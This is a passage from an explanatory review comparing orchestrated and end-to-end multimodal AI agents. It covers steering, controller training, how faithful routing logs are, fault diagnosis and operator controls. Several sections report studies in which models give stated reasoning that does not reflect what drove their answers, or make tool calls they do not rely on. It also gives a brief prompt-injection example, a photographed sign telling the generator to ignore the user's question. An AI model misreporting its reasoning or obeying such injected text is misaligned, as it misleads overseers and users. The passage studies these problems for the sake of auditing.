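Khayatan, Shukor and colleagues (2025) give a detailed demonstration in *Analyzing Fine-tuning Representation Shift for Multimodal LLMs Steering*. Most of their experiments use LLaVA, which connects an image encoder to a 7-billion-parameter language model through a small trained connector. They call their method "training-free" because it doesn't change the model's weights, so the term isn't exclusive to orchestration.

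To find concepts, researchers run many images through the model and record the vector at a chosen layer for each one, often at the point where the model produces a particular word, such as "bus". They then group similar vectors and treat the centre of each group as a concept. To interpret a concept, they look at the images that activate it most strongly and the words the model's output layer associates with it. One concept for "bus" might be linked to stations and markets, and another to colours.

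Steering uses the difference between two groups of vectors. Suppose A contains vectors from ordinary examples and B contains vectors from examples with the desired kind of output. The steering direction s, and the altered vector for a new input, are:

> s = average of B − average of A
>
> new vector = old vector + α × s

The number α sets the strength of the change, and Khayatan and colleagues normally use 1. A finer version calculates the direction from one concept to another, so it can target "man" and "person", for instance, without shifting every caption in the same way. They usually make the change at the last layer, where steering worked best.

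| Aim of the steering | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| More yes-or-no answers | 366 | 557 |
| More captions about places | 430 | 796 |
| More captions about colours | 1,309 | 2,561 |
| More captions about sentiments | 2 | 48 |
| Fewer harmful requests answered (out of 100) | 45 | 5 |

The safety result comes from a different model, Qwen2-VL-Instruct. Multimodal models tend to refuse a harmful request more reliably when it arrives as text alone than when part of it is in an image. Khayatan and colleagues used the difference between the model's internal vectors in the two cases as the steering direction. The effect is large for such a simple change, though 100 requests is a small test.

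Other results were less consistent. The finer method replaced gendered words with neutral ones in 632 of LLaVA's 794 gendered captions, but in only 300 of 926 for Qwen2-VL-Instruct. Steering LLaVA from "yes" to "no" changed 828 answers and lowered accuracy on unrelated types of question by about two points. Steering it from "white" to "black" was much less precise. "Black" appeared 441 more times but "white" only 98 fewer, so many of the new "black" answers must have replaced answers other than "white". Accuracy on that category, which covers questions about things like colours and objects, fell from 71.1% to 58.4%.

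Operators would want to know about such side effects before steering a deployed assistant. Khayatan and colleagues also note a more basic limitation. The method assumes that a concept corresponds to a straight direction among the vectors, which isn't true of some concepts.

The same tools can show what training has changed. Khayatan and colleagues fine-tuned LLaVA to pay more attention to places, colours or sentiments and compared its concepts before and after. Some concepts became slightly more specialised, while others disappeared or turned into something else. Adding the average change to the original model's concepts partly reproduced the fine-tuned ones, and worked better when individual examples had all moved in a similar direction. A developer could use this comparison to check whether fine-tuning had changed more than intended.

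All this makes a good case that end-to-end models can be inspected, but a weaker case for preferring them. Khayatan and colleagues studied models that take images and text, and the vision experts in Xie and colleagues' system are models of the same kind, so an engineer could steer those experts too. The advantage of a single network is that an engineer can follow information from the sound or image to the answer without a text hand-over in the middle. But only people who have the weights can do this. A company that rents GPT-Live can't probe or steer its internal vectors, whereas it can read the text that passes between rented models in an orchestrated system.

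### Keeping the parts and training the controller

Orchestra-o1 (Zhang and colleagues, June 2026) still uses text to pass work between models. In each round, its text-based main agent either answers or delegates one or more sub-tasks to sub-agents. For each sub-task, it specifies an instruction, any useful context from earlier rounds, the model to use and the tools that model may use. Independent sub-tasks run in parallel. The main agent then reads summaries of the results and decides what to do next, for up to ten rounds.

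One question includes an audio clip and a photograph, and the answer must be a time in UTC, the international reference time. The main agent sends the clip to one sub-agent, which reports that the equinox falls on 23 September at 7:49 a.m. It sends the photograph to another, which recognises the Prague Astronomical Clock. With both reports, the main agent can work out that Prague is two hours ahead of UTC in September, and it answers 5:49. Each intermediate fact appears in the record, so a person can check it.

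Orchestra-o1-8B, the trained controller, is based on Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. Zhang and colleagues collected successful runs by the GPT-5 version and had another model write variations on the questions, which gave them about 1,200 verified examples. They discarded any question that a strong language model could answer without the images, audio or video. They then split each successful run into individual decisions, so that the small model could practise choosing the next step from the same point in the run.

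For each position, the model proposes eight decisions, and a separate language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, scores them:

> reward = 0.1 × format + 0.1 × action + 0.2 × tools + 0.6 × decision quality

The format score measures whether the decision is valid structured text, and the action score measures whether it requests a permitted action with suitable details. The tools score covers the choice of tools and sub-tasks, and decision quality covers the overall judgement, including whether to delegate or stop. A perfectly formatted decision that uses the wrong tools and makes no progress scores only 0.2. Training makes decisions that score above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely.

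This training takes much less compute because the sub-agents don't have to run. The scoring model receives the correct answer and GPT-5's decision, but it can also reward a different plan that seems likely to work.

### What the training adds

Zhang and colleagues tested the system on OmniGAIA, a set of 360 questions that require evidence from media and often from the web. All the systems in the table had access to tools.

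| System | Trained to delegate in Orchestra-o1? | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 working alone with Orchestra-o1's tools | Not applicable | 53.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, an end-to-end model | Not applicable | 62.5% |
| Orchestra-o1 with GPT-5 | No | 72.8% |
| Qwen3-8B working alone | Not applicable | 12.5% |
| Best earlier open model, OmniAtlas | Not applicable | 20.8% |
| Orchestra-o1 with Qwen3-8B | No | 26.3% |
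| Orchestra-o1-8B | Yes | 30.0% |

The two GPT-5 results give the most informative comparison because they use the same language model and tools. Orchestration added 18.9 points, but it doesn't always help. An earlier framework, AOrchestra, scored only 40.0% with GPT-5. Zhang and colleagues also argue mathematically that specialised sub-agents preserve more information, but their argument depends on the main agent losing nothing relevant when it combines the sub-agents' reports.

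The 72.8% result, which is often the headline, came from a controller that nobody had trained for the system, so it supports the training-free side. The framework raised the small controller's accuracy by 13.8 points, and training added another 3.7, or about 13 questions out of 360. Orchestra-o1-8B clearly beat OmniAtlas, but so did the same 8B model without the extra training.

Newer systems have changed the ranking. In June, Orchestra-o1 led the best end-to-end model in its comparison by about ten points. *Omni-Decision* (Ma, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reached 81.4% with GPT-5.2 as an untrained controller and Gemini 3.1 Pro as the expert for images, sound and video. Gemini 3.1 Pro alone reached 79.4%, about two points, or seven questions, lower. Omni-Decision also cost less, at roughly $1.20 per question against $2.80. The Qwen Team's September report gives 78.6% for Gemini 3.8 Flash and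 74.0% for Qwen3.8-Omni, both without an external agent framework.

Ma and colleagues' controller works from an evidence ledger, a structured list of open questions, established facts, their sources and any contradictions. Another call to the same language model checks each new result before ordinary code adds it to the ledger. When they replaced the ledger with the raw history, accuracy fell to 60.3%. Organising the record therefore raised accuracy by 21 points without changing any model's weights.

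They also trained two weaker controllers on records of successful runs, and the gains were strikingly close to those of Zhang and colleagues.

| Controller | Source | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Zhang and colleagues | 26.3% | 30.0% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Ma and colleagues | 46.9% | 50.6% |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B | Ma and colleagues | 14.7% | 18.6% |

In each case, training added just under four points. Replacing the controller with a stronger ready-made model helped far more. In the same system, GLM-5.2 scored 75.0% without any training for the task. On this evidence, a developer who can use a stronger model should probably try that before training. Training makes more sense for someone who needs a small controller, perhaps to run it privately or cheaply. The training runs were modest (Zhang and colleagues used a single machine with eight processors), so larger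 ones might achieve more.

### What a trained controller's record reveals

Orchestra-o1-8B leaves the same kind of log as the untrained version, so its log is just as readable. Each decision also includes a "reasoning" field, in which the controller explains its choice. The log of calls remains accurate after training because ordinary code carries out the calls. The explanations may not be accurate, because the controller writes them itself.

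None of the four parts of the reward checks whether that explanation is true. The scoring model reads the whole decision, so a persuasive explanation could raise the score even if it had little to do with the choice. A final answer that matches the correct one also gets top marks for decision quality, so a lucky guess can score as high on that measure as an answer based on the sub-agents' reports. Zhang and colleagues reduced this risk by removing questions that a model could answer without the media, but the controller might still guess from incomplete evidence.

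This is a version of the problem that Surís and colleagues saw in neural module networks, where training for correct answers could leave a module with a misleading name. Orchestra-o1's training is less prone to it than training on final answers alone, because the scoring model evaluates every decision and would probably give a low score to a sub-task that made no sense to a reader. Still, Zhang and colleagues measured accuracy and cost, and didn't test whether training made the stated reasons more or less faithful.

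Research on similar systems suggests that a trained controller's record may be misleading. *OmniSeek* (2026) warns that an agent trained only to imitate good examples can copy the format of tool calls while relying on one modality. Its record might show that it retrieved both the sound and the picture, although the picture alone determined the answer. The developers added rewards for using tools and for questions that need both modalities. The reward for using tools could distort the record in another way, since an agent may make a call because calls are rewarded. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) reports that when models write out their reasoning, ordinary reinforcement learning can raise the reward while the model relies on shortcuts that its written reasoning doesn't adequately disclose.

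Training can also improve how faithfully a model reports its reasoning. According to the survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), models trained to reason do this better than the models they were built from, though still far from perfectly. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) argues that training for shorter reasoning does not necessarily make it less faithful. The effect seems to depend on what the training rewards, so developers would have to measure it for each controller.

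Luyan Zhang's *MCP* (2025) describes a system that learns its routing through reinforcement learning, and reports a 90% score from human ratings of interpretability. That is encouraging if the aim is a readable record. But Jacovi and Goldberg argued that people can't judge from an explanation alone whether it matches what the model did, so such ratings can't settle whether the record is accurate.

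A better check compares an agent's claims with the evidence it retrieved. *Open-OmniCoach* (2026) notes that trained agents still make claims that the evidence they inspected doesn't support. Its developers go through failed runs, compare the key steps with the sound and frames the agent had examined, and find the first error. A stronger model then continues from that point with an explicit correction, and the corrected run becomes training data. The comparison can catch an unsupported claim, but a claim that fits the evidence will pass even if the agent reached it some other way.

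## Whether the routing record explains the answer

A complete and accurate routing record can still fail to explain the answer. In Xie and colleagues' system, each stored result includes its evidence key, the turn number and the name of the model that produced it. From these details and the call log, an engineer can tell which expert ran, exactly what input it received and what text it returned.

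The record doesn't show why the controller chose that expert, since the controller may output only control tokens. The choice between experts of different sizes is even less clear. On MMBench-EN, about 70% of the vision calls went to the 32-billion-parameter expert and the rest to the 72-billion one. Xie and colleagues explain that simple cases go to lighter experts, but none of the tokens they list specifies a size, so an engineer can't tell from the token how the system judged a question to be simple.

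The record also doesn't show why the expert wrote that description. The expert is a large trained network, and its output is as hard to explain as an end-to-end model's. Nor can a reader tell from the record how the generator used the description, because the generator also receives the condensed memory and the record doesn't link phrases in the reply to the text that led to them.

*Agent-Omni* (2025) describes another training-free system, which logs more. Its controller writes out its interpretation of the user's request, a list of sub-questions for each expert, and a judgment of whether the combined answer is complete. The system stores each sub-question with its answer. These records show the reader much more of the plan, but a language model wrote the plan, and it may not reflect what determined the choice of experts. The paper claims "transparency and interpretability", but its four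 research questions concern accuracy, cost, the choice of models and the number of rounds.

### A dog, a car and a woman

Xie and colleagues illustrate their system with a short video in which a dog runs as a car approaches. The user asks aloud, "What happened?" The controller requests vision, and the vision expert produces a description of the dog noticing the car and moving away. The example reply is "The woman is telling the dog to watch out for cars."

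The researchers wrote both texts as illustrations, so the mismatch isn't evidence that the system makes this mistake. Still, anyone who compares the reply with the quoted description can see that the description doesn't support it, because it mentions no woman and no speech. The controller requested only vision, so no audio expert transcribed the video's soundtrack. If the full description and the condensed memory don't mention a woman either, the generator must have added her.

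It is unknown why the generator added her. Language models learn which events tend to occur together, so a warning may have been a likely way to continue a story about a dog and a car. The generator's instructions might also have encouraged it. The routing record is consistent with either explanation.

The reply might be true, but an engineer has to watch the video to find out. The vision expert works from sampled frames, so it could have missed a woman who was in the video. It could also have detected her and left her out.

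A reply that matches the description is harder to judge, because the generator may have guessed it from the question. If the assistant had answered "What happened?" by saying that a dog avoided a car, the description would almost certainly be the source, since the question doesn't mention a dog. But if the user asked whether the dog got out of the car's way, the generator might say yes whatever the description contained, and the record would look just as convincing. An engineer could test whether the reply depends on the description by changing the description, running the generator again and seeing whether the reply changes.

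### Do the parts do what their names say?

A record that names a "vision expert" is useful only if that component does the job its name suggests. In *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks*, Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues (2020) tested whether the modules did so in neural module networks, the older systems that Surís and colleagues criticised for training all their modules together.

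The networks received two images and had to decide whether a sentence about them was true. For "All the dogs are black", the program finds the dogs, picks out the black ones, counts both groups and compares the counts. In one case the network correctly answered "false" although its "find" module had missed a dog. The module had merged the finding and filtering steps.

Subramanian and colleagues had experts draw boxes around the objects that each module should have returned in 536 examples. The researchers also supplied correct programs, so poor planning couldn't explain any errors. They scored the modules by F1, which combines the share of returned boxes that were right with the share of right boxes that were returned. The highest possible score was 0.89, because the modules had to choose from an imperfect set of boxes.

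| Version of the network | Accuracy of answers | Module score (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Counting module has access to the image | 71.2% | 0.11 |
| Counting module has no access to the image | 69.6% | 0.28 |
| As above, with "find" and "filter" first trained on their own tasks | 69.6% | 0.36 |
| As above, with each module also limited to its own words in the sentence | 68.7% | 0.47 |

The most accurate version had modules that barely performed their stated tasks. Its counting module received the image as input, so it could do the finding and filtering itself. A developer who chose by accuracy alone would have picked the version with the most misleading trace.

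These results support part of the case for orchestration. Ready-made experts learn their own tasks before anyone connects them, and such training raised the module score. The generator in Xie and colleagues' system never receives the image, so it can't take over the vision expert's work as the counting module did.

However, the score measures whether a module's output was correct, and a ready-made expert can also be wrong. Even in the best version, the "find" module scored 0.71 for dogs and only 0.05 for safety pins, a difference that readers can't tell from the module's name.

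The last row of the table suggests another problem. When the "find" module had access to the whole sentence, it failed to find any llamas in one image, apparently because it was searching for llamas that were eating. Xie and colleagues' router includes the user's question in its request to an expert. This probably makes descriptions more relevant, but a leading question could also influence what the expert reports, and a later reader might mistake the result for a neutral description.

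### Does the returned evidence decide the answer?

Even a correct description explains the answer only if the answer depends on it. *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest direct test, using models that can zoom in on part of an image before answering. A log of such a run looks persuasive because the model requests a close-up, receives it and then answers.

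The researchers replaced each close-up the model requested with one of the same shape from elsewhere in the image. The table shows the results on V\*, a test about small details in images. The last column gives the share of normal runs that they classed as "calling without looking", meaning that either the model was already nearly certain before its first request or no close-up noticeably improved its chance of choosing the right answer.

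| Model | Accuracy with requested close-ups | Accuracy with irrelevant close-ups | "Calling without looking" |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 83.3% | 83.8% | 72.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 91.1% | 30.4% | 70.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 86.4% | 38.2% | 58.6% |
| Mini-o3 | 87.8% | 23.6% | 34.6% |

DeepEyes performed as well when given irrelevant close-ups as when given the ones it had requested. The close-ups usually didn't influence its answers, but a reader who saw one listed before an answer in the log would naturally assume that it had.

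Qwen3-VL-8B rarely needed the close-ups, but irrelevant ones greatly reduced its accuracy. The models often detected that a close-up didn't match their request and requested another, and Qwen3-VL-8B used up its permitted calls in 59% of these runs. Forcing the models to answer at that point recovered only part of the lost accuracy. So a bad result can cause a wrong answer even when a good result would have made no difference, and a log may be more useful for explaining a model's failures than its successes.

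Wang and colleagues also measured the effect of single close-ups. They defined a model's lead as the probability it gave the correct option minus the probability of the strongest wrong one. They then compared the lead after the real close-up with the lead after an irrelevant one:

> contribution of the image content = lead after the real close-up − lead after the irrelevant close-up

For DeepEyes, the lead grew by an average of 0.41 after a real close-up and 0.36 after an irrelevant one, so the content added only 0.05 and most of the increase came from making a request at all. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the increases were 0.20 and almost zero, so nearly all of the gain came from the content. A list of calls and outputs would not show this difference between the two models.

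A correct answer does not guarantee that the evidence was relevant. *FaithEyes* (2026) cites earlier work in which only about half of correctly answered samples included a tool call that captured the object in question.

These findings don't transfer directly to Xie and colleagues' system. The models tested could still see the original image, so they could ignore a close-up, whereas a text-only generator gets its information about a picture only from the description. Its replies should therefore depend on the description more often, especially for details that nobody could guess. Wang and colleagues tested only zooming, and only in open models, but they note that researchers could test a text-reading tool in the same way, by replacing its output with text from another part of the image. An engineer could also test the descriptions in a routing record by replacing them.

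### The router's log and the model's own account

The evidence is discouraging on whether asking the models for their reasons can fill the gaps in the record. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) describes a test of eight open models on more than 5,000 pairs of images. An editing program removed one object, such as a backpack, from each image. The researchers measured how much the probabilities of the answers shifted and whether the model's explanation mentioned the object. If explanations reflected what influenced the answers, the models would mention an object more often when removing it caused a large shift.

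The relationship was weak. For reasoning written before the answer, the average correlation was 0.20 on one set of questions and 0.13 on the other, where zero means no relationship. For explanations written after the answer, it was higher, at 0.30 and 0.26. One of the eight models was Qwen2.5-VL-32B, which Xie and colleagues use as a vision expert, and its correlations for reasoning before the answer were 0.19 and 0.10. Mistakes in the automatic editing and scoring probably lower all these numbers somewhat (in a check of 141 examples, 88% of the edits were correct). Even so, an engineer who asked this model to justify a description shouldn't put much weight on the justification.

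In the same study, a simpler, weaker test made almost every model look faithful. It counted a failure only when removing an object changed the model's top answer and the explanation didn't mention that object. The top answer rarely changed, so the average scores were between 0.90 and 0.95.

*SPD-Faith Bench* (Lv, Feng and colleagues, 2026) used a different task, in which models had to compare images and describe small differences. The models sometimes failed to perceive a difference, and their reasoning sometimes did not match what they had perceived.

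The router's log of calls is more reliable than the generator's reply because ordinary code writes the log. If the vision expert times out and the generator replies anyway, the reply might confidently describe a picture that no expert examined, but the log would contain no description. A programming error could make the log wrong, but training a model to give persuasive answers would not affect it.

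Some logs also contain a model's own explanations, such as the statement of the user's intent in *Agent-Omni* or the "reasoning" field in Orchestra-o1. Logging these explanations doesn't make them more reliable. An auditor should keep them separate from the list of calls, because the list's accuracy can make them look more trustworthy than they are.

### Finding a fault from a log

Supporters of orchestration can accept this and still argue that a partial record narrows the search for a fault. Researchers now have a fair amount of evidence on how well people and models find faults from logs, mostly from systems where several language-model agents work together.

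Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, collected 184 failures from 127 such systems in a dataset called Who&When. Three experts read the logs and marked the responsible agent and the decisive step, the earliest one whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. Although the logs were readable text, this took the experts 84 hours in total, nearly half an hour per failure, and they were unsure about 15% to 30% of their first judgements.

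The researchers then gave the logs to GPT-4o. The best method for finding the responsible agent was right in 53.5% of cases, and a different method was best for finding the exact step, at 14.2%. Random guessing, averaged in the same way, would have been right in about 21% and 12% of cases. The logs therefore helped considerably in finding the agent but hardly at all in finding the step.

Part of the difficulty was that Who&When's logs contain what each agent wrote but not what it received. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) judged that at least 21% of the failures in Who&When can't be reliably diagnosed for this reason. They assembled 220 new failures with complete logs and measured the effect of removing parts of them. The metadata in the table describes the system's design and how its agents were set up.

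| Contents of the log | Found the responsible component | Found the exact step |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs, outputs and metadata | 66% | 30% |
| No metadata | 57% | 23% |
| No inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Neither inputs nor metadata | 54% | 17% |

Letting the diagnosing model re-run the system and test its suspicions raised the last figure for complete logs from 30% to 33%.

A routing record should therefore store the exact text that the controller and the generator received. Xie and colleagues describe a record that runs from tokens to outputs and doesn't list those texts. An engineer could probably reconstruct them from the memory, since its entries have turn numbers and a fixed scoring rule selects what the models see, but saving them at the time would be simpler and safer. In the dog and car case, the saved text would show whether the woman was already in the generator's input.

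A routing record can show where information came from without showing where an error was introduced. *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) gives an example much like the dog and the car. A program correctly identified Braintree and Honolulu as the two US presidential birthplaces farthest apart. The next agent misread this as Honolulu and Quincy, and the mistake reached the final answer. A log linking the answer to the program's output would be accurate, but a careless reader could blame the program.

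Guo and colleagues had a model check important hand-overs and judge whether the receiving agent had used its source correctly. Across 1,228 failures, their full method found the decisive step 2 to 11 percentage points more often than giving the same model the whole log at once. Tracing the flow of information had mixed effects by itself, but adding the checks raised accuracy by 2.4 to 3.4 points. These modest gains suggest that a record is more useful for comparing each part's input with its output than for following the order of events.

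Text alone is not enough to diagnose faults that involve images. *Fine-MFA* (Zhao, Gu and colleagues, 2026) examined 270 failures by agents that operate computers or act in simulated physical environments. In 145 of them, at least one critical fact could be established only from an image. In one case, an agent misread a grade B on a worksheet as an A, applied the full allowance instead of 80% about fifty steps later, and then entered an inflated amount. The agent's reasoning gave the grade as A, so the mistake could be found only by checking the image of the worksheet.

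A routing record has the same weakness, because the expert's description may not match the picture. An engineer can use the evidence key to find the original file and check the description against it, but only until the operator deletes the file, which some operators do quickly, perhaps for privacy.

Zhao and colleagues also found that a diagnosis can be well supported and still wrong. Their best set-up, using GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 75.7 out of 100 for citing sound evidence but only 39.3 for locating the original error. When it explained how an error had spread, the record supported most of the links it proposed (84.9). But it scored only 15.0 for identifying the events that human annotators had marked, and 2.9 for connecting them correctly. An engineer who accepts the first explanation that fits the log could easily make the same mistake.

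These studies have two limitations. First, some use artificial failures. Who&When Pro, which *ReCast* (2026) describes, contains 12,326 failures that researchers made by inserting one error into a successful run. This makes the cause certain, but inserted errors may be easier or harder to spot than natural ones. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) reports that on another dataset, a simple classifier that reads one turn at a time ties with GPT-4.1 overall only because its better results on inserted errors offset its worse results on natural ones. Second, language models diagnosed the failures, so the scores don't measure how well engineers would do with the same logs.

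Xie and colleagues' records should be much easier to diagnose than most of these. The longest logs in Who&When have 130 steps, and accuracy on those fell almost to zero. A single spoken question in Xie and colleagues' system involves a recogniser, a controller, a router with its memory, usually one expert, and a generator. An engineer investigating the woman in the reply could confirm within minutes that the recogniser heard the question correctly and that the controller requested vision. They could then compare the description with the video to see whether the expert had missed her. Long conversations are harder to diagnose, because a mistake in an early description can resurface many turns later.

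An end-to-end model produces no comparable record by default. If it gave the same reply about the woman and the dog, its developer would have only the video, the question and the reply. The developer could ask the model to describe the video, but it would write that description after the reply. If the description left out the woman, that would not explain why the reply had included her.

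## Whether operators gain control

OpenAI sells end-to-end voice models. Its guide to choosing an architecture, *Voice agents*, suggests GPT-Live for conversations in which both sides can talk at once, but it still suggests the older design, a cascade, for developers who want to inspect or change the text between stages. For instance, they could check a request against company policy before the text model answers it, and produce speech only after the system reaches an approved answer.

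A cascade gives developers more places to put such controls, but their reliability depends on what enforces them. Code that rejects unlisted calls will do so every time unless it has a bug, while a language model whose prompt forbids those calls will probably comply but may not. Orchestrated and end-to-end systems both rely on a mix of code and model compliance, and the mix varies with the kind of control.

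### Forbidding or forcing a call

In Xie and colleagues' system, a router checks the controller's output before running any expert. If the check fails, no expert runs, and the system either keeps listening or gives a short reply based on text alone. The controller's prompt asks for valid output too, but the router's code guarantees that invalid output won't run an expert. The router's table of experts also sets a time limit for each one. An operator who deletes the vision expert's entry from this table can be sure that no request for it will run.

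Forcing a call is harder, because nothing in the protocol makes the controller request vision when the traveller asks about the departure board. An operator could add a rule to the router that sends every new photograph to the vision expert, but the system would then process many pictures that nobody had asked about.

Developers who use an end-to-end model can enforce similar rules on anything outside the model. GPT-Live hands difficult tasks to a second model, and OpenAI lets developers require that second model to call a tool, name the tool it must call, or forbid it from using tools. But these settings take effect only after GPT-Live has handed over a task, and developers can influence whether it does so only through its prompt.

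The application's own code can also block an action. In an example from OpenAI's *Migrate to GPT-Live*, a caller without permission asks an assistant to change another person's appointment. The guide tells developers to block the change in code and then to check the booking record as well as the assistant's reply, because a spoken refusal doesn't by itself prevent the change.

*Latency, Speech Recognition and Turn-Taking in Voice Agents for Spanish Phone Negotiation* (Popoca Moran, de Avila-Armenta and colleagues, 2026) applied the same code-enforced limit to both designs. It compared GPT-Live with two cascades, built with the open-source frameworks Pipecat and LiveKit, as agents that negotiate freight prices by phone. All three had the same instructions and four tools, and a program played the same recorded lines to each. One tool checked a proposed price and returned only "accepted" or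 "rejected". The maximum, 21,000 pesos, was stored only in that tool, so no caller could talk the language model into revealing it.

The model still decided when to use the tools. Each cascade called at least one tool in about 65% of its responses, and GPT-Live did so in 33%. Systems given identical instructions and tools can therefore behave very differently, though this gap doesn't prove that GPT-Live skipped any necessary checks.

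A permitted tool call can also be wrong. In a separate test of 15 calls per system, the recorded carrier sometimes said "ok" or "uh-huh" while the agent was talking, only to show it was listening. Three Pipecat calls and two LiveKit calls ended with the agent registering an agreement after such an "ok", and no GPT-Live call did. These counts are small, and Popoca Moran and colleagues didn't test them statistically. A router that checks only permissions and format would have allowed the tool call in all five cases, because the tool was on the list and the request was valid.

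Xie and colleagues' router has the same limit, whether the mistake is in the controller's request or the generator's answer. Text passed between the parts can also carry hostile instructions, such as a line on a photographed sign telling the generator to ignore the user's question.

### Stopping an answer

Xie and colleagues report that cancelling unfinished speech and expert calls after an interruption saves more than 90% of the computation scheduled for the abandoned reply. They also report that the system becomes less responsive when interruptions come in quick succession.

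The saving matters to whoever pays for the processors, but it is little evidence of control, because a system that stopped at every cough would save just as much. Users would care more about how often the system mistakes other sounds for an interruption and how long it takes to stop speaking, but Xie and colleagues report neither.

The paper also describes two ways to trigger the cancellation. In the main text, the system reports new speech to the controller, which then issues the stop command. In the pseudocode, code cancels the work as soon as it detects speech during playback, before the controller runs. A prompt could instruct the controller to ignore an "mhm", but the user would have to wait for a 14-billion-parameter model to run. Code is faster and more predictable, but it would cut the assistant off at every "mhm".

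Popoca Moran and colleagues found that two cascades, Pipecat and LiveKit, stopped speaking at almost every backchannel (a short sign of attention such as "uh-huh") under their default settings. Pipecat stops after 0.2 seconds of detected speech and LiveKit after 0.5, and neither requires a minimum number of words. Developers can change how the cascades handle interruptions, but GPT-Live offers no settings for this.

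*InteractionBench* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven voice systems on synthesised English speech, including GPT-Live, Google's Gemini Live and a simple cascade. The table shows how often four of them passed tests of about 30 items each.

| System | Waited through a 1.5-second pause | Kept to its answer when the user said "ok" or "mhm" | Answered a request that interrupted it |
|---|---|---|---|
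| GPT-Live | 77% | 97% | 93% |
| GPT-Realtime | 87% | 50% | 90% |
| Gemini Live | 46% | 83% | 100% |
| Cascade | 0% | 100% | 23% |

The cascade's perfect score in the middle column is misleading. It doesn't listen while it speaks, so an "mhm" can't affect it, but this also makes it handle real interruptions badly. It failed every pause because it treats half a second of silence as the end of a turn. Better cascades exist, and He and colleagues cite one that handles pauses well because it doesn't rely on silence to detect the end of a turn.

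Connection delay also partly explains why GPT-Live appears to wait through users' pauses. He and colleagues timed each system from the user's end, where GPT-Live's speech arrived about 1.5 seconds late. By the server's clock, it started speaking during 28 of the 30 pauses. Removing the delay lowered its overall timing score from 86% to 56%, so a faster connection could make it interrupt people more.

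End-to-end models can have adjustable turn detectors too. He and colleagues ran both GPT-Realtime and Gemini Live with a detector that waited for 500 milliseconds of silence, and set Gemini Live's to high sensitivity. Operators can therefore adjust turn detection without a cascade if the model's provider offers the setting.

The two measurements missing from Xie and colleagues' paper are feasible. *The Voice on the Line* (2026) counts false interruptions in LiveKit agents that talk to simulated phone callers. An interruption is false if the agent pauses when the caller hasn't spoken in the previous two seconds. With a voice filter tuned for such agents, there were 0.86 false interruptions per minute of agent speech. Background voices were the hardest noise to filter out because they are also speech.

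*VoiceChat-TTS* (Casanova, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compares how quickly the same speech synthesiser falls silent with a learned stop and with one enforced by code. In both versions, a special token marks when the user starts to interrupt. The synthesiser either stops because it was trained to respond to the token, or the surrounding program forces it to be silent.

| How the speech stops | Stopped within 320 milliseconds | Average time to stop |
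|---|---|---|
| Learned response to the token | 96.8% | 228 milliseconds |
| Silence forced by code | 100% | 90 milliseconds |

This is the cleanest comparison here of learned and enforced control, because nothing else about the system changed. The learned response already worked well, and enforcing silence in code made it faster and removed the remaining failures. The test placed the token exactly where the interruption began, so the times exclude any delay in detecting the interruption, and the results don't cover false alarms. The experiment also gives no reason to avoid training, because the synthesiser that the code silenced was itself trained.

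Developers can silence GPT-Live in much the same way. OpenAI's *Control a GPT-Live session from your server* explains that an application can send an instruction to stop speaking, but that a developer who needs to block the audio must mute or discard it in the player. Neither method cancels work that GPT-Live has already handed to the second model, so the application has to stop that work separately and should check that it stopped. Xie and colleagues' system has an advantage because one interruption can cancel both the speech and the expert calls. *Joi-Bench-Task* (2026) includes tests in which users withdraw a request or change its priority while the agent is still working on it.

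After it stops talking for an interruption, an assistant also has to respond appropriately. *IHBench* (Salimi, Ma and colleagues, 2026) examined what 27 configurations of audio models said after an interruption. After an "mm-hm", the assistant should continue its sentence exactly where it stopped. OpenAI's audio models did this in 7% to 31% of cases and Google's Gemini 2.5 models in 62% to 68%, but the newer Gemini 3 models did so in only 13% to 32%. Commercial models did no better overall when they received the user's words as text instead of sound. Switching to a cascade may therefore not help much, because the language model still has to work out how to resume.

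To resume correctly, the system also needs a record of how much the user heard. In Xie and colleagues' pseudocode, the system saves the whole reply to memory before playback begins. If the traveller interrupts halfway through, the controller could later treat the second half as already heard. According to the paper, the system doesn't save cancelled segments of speech, but that wouldn't help if the full text were already in memory. A developer would need to record where playback stopped and trim the saved reply to match.

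### Correcting a misheard word

Suppose the station is noisy and the recogniser transcribes "Leeds" as "Neath", producing "Which platform does the Neath train leave from?" If the traveller notices the error on a screen and corrects the word before the controller runs, the vision expert receives the right question and returns the row for Leeds, which the generator uses to answer. The traveller can make this correction without knowing anything about the models.

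The same edit might not work a few seconds later, after the vision expert has searched the photograph for Neath. The expert's description might record only that the board lists no train to Neath. Because the evidence key identifies the photograph and not the question, the router would reuse this description for the corrected question, and the generator would still have no platform for Leeds. The operator would also have to delete or replace the stored description.

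Xie and colleagues don't describe a step for editing the transcript, and few people would have time to edit it during a live conversation. Code could correct some errors, perhaps by comparing place names with the station's timetable, or the assistant could ask "Did you say Leeds?" when the recogniser's confidence was low. There is little evidence on how well people make such corrections. Gupta and Kembhavi's users got better results by rewording their instructions, but they didn't edit the programs or the intermediate results.

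Cascades may also need more correction in the first place. Popoca Moran and colleagues compared the transcripts with what the recorded carrier had said.

| System | Errors in all words | Errors in amounts of money |
|---|---|---|
| Pipecat cascade | 6.0% | 13.0% |
| LiveKit cascade | 4.9% | 12.6% |
| GPT-Live | 1.5% | 2.9% |

Both cascades used the same recogniser, so a better one might narrow the gap. All the recordings also came from one speaker. Still, the cascades got amounts wrong more than twice as often as words in general, and amounts are what an operator would most want to correct in a price negotiation.

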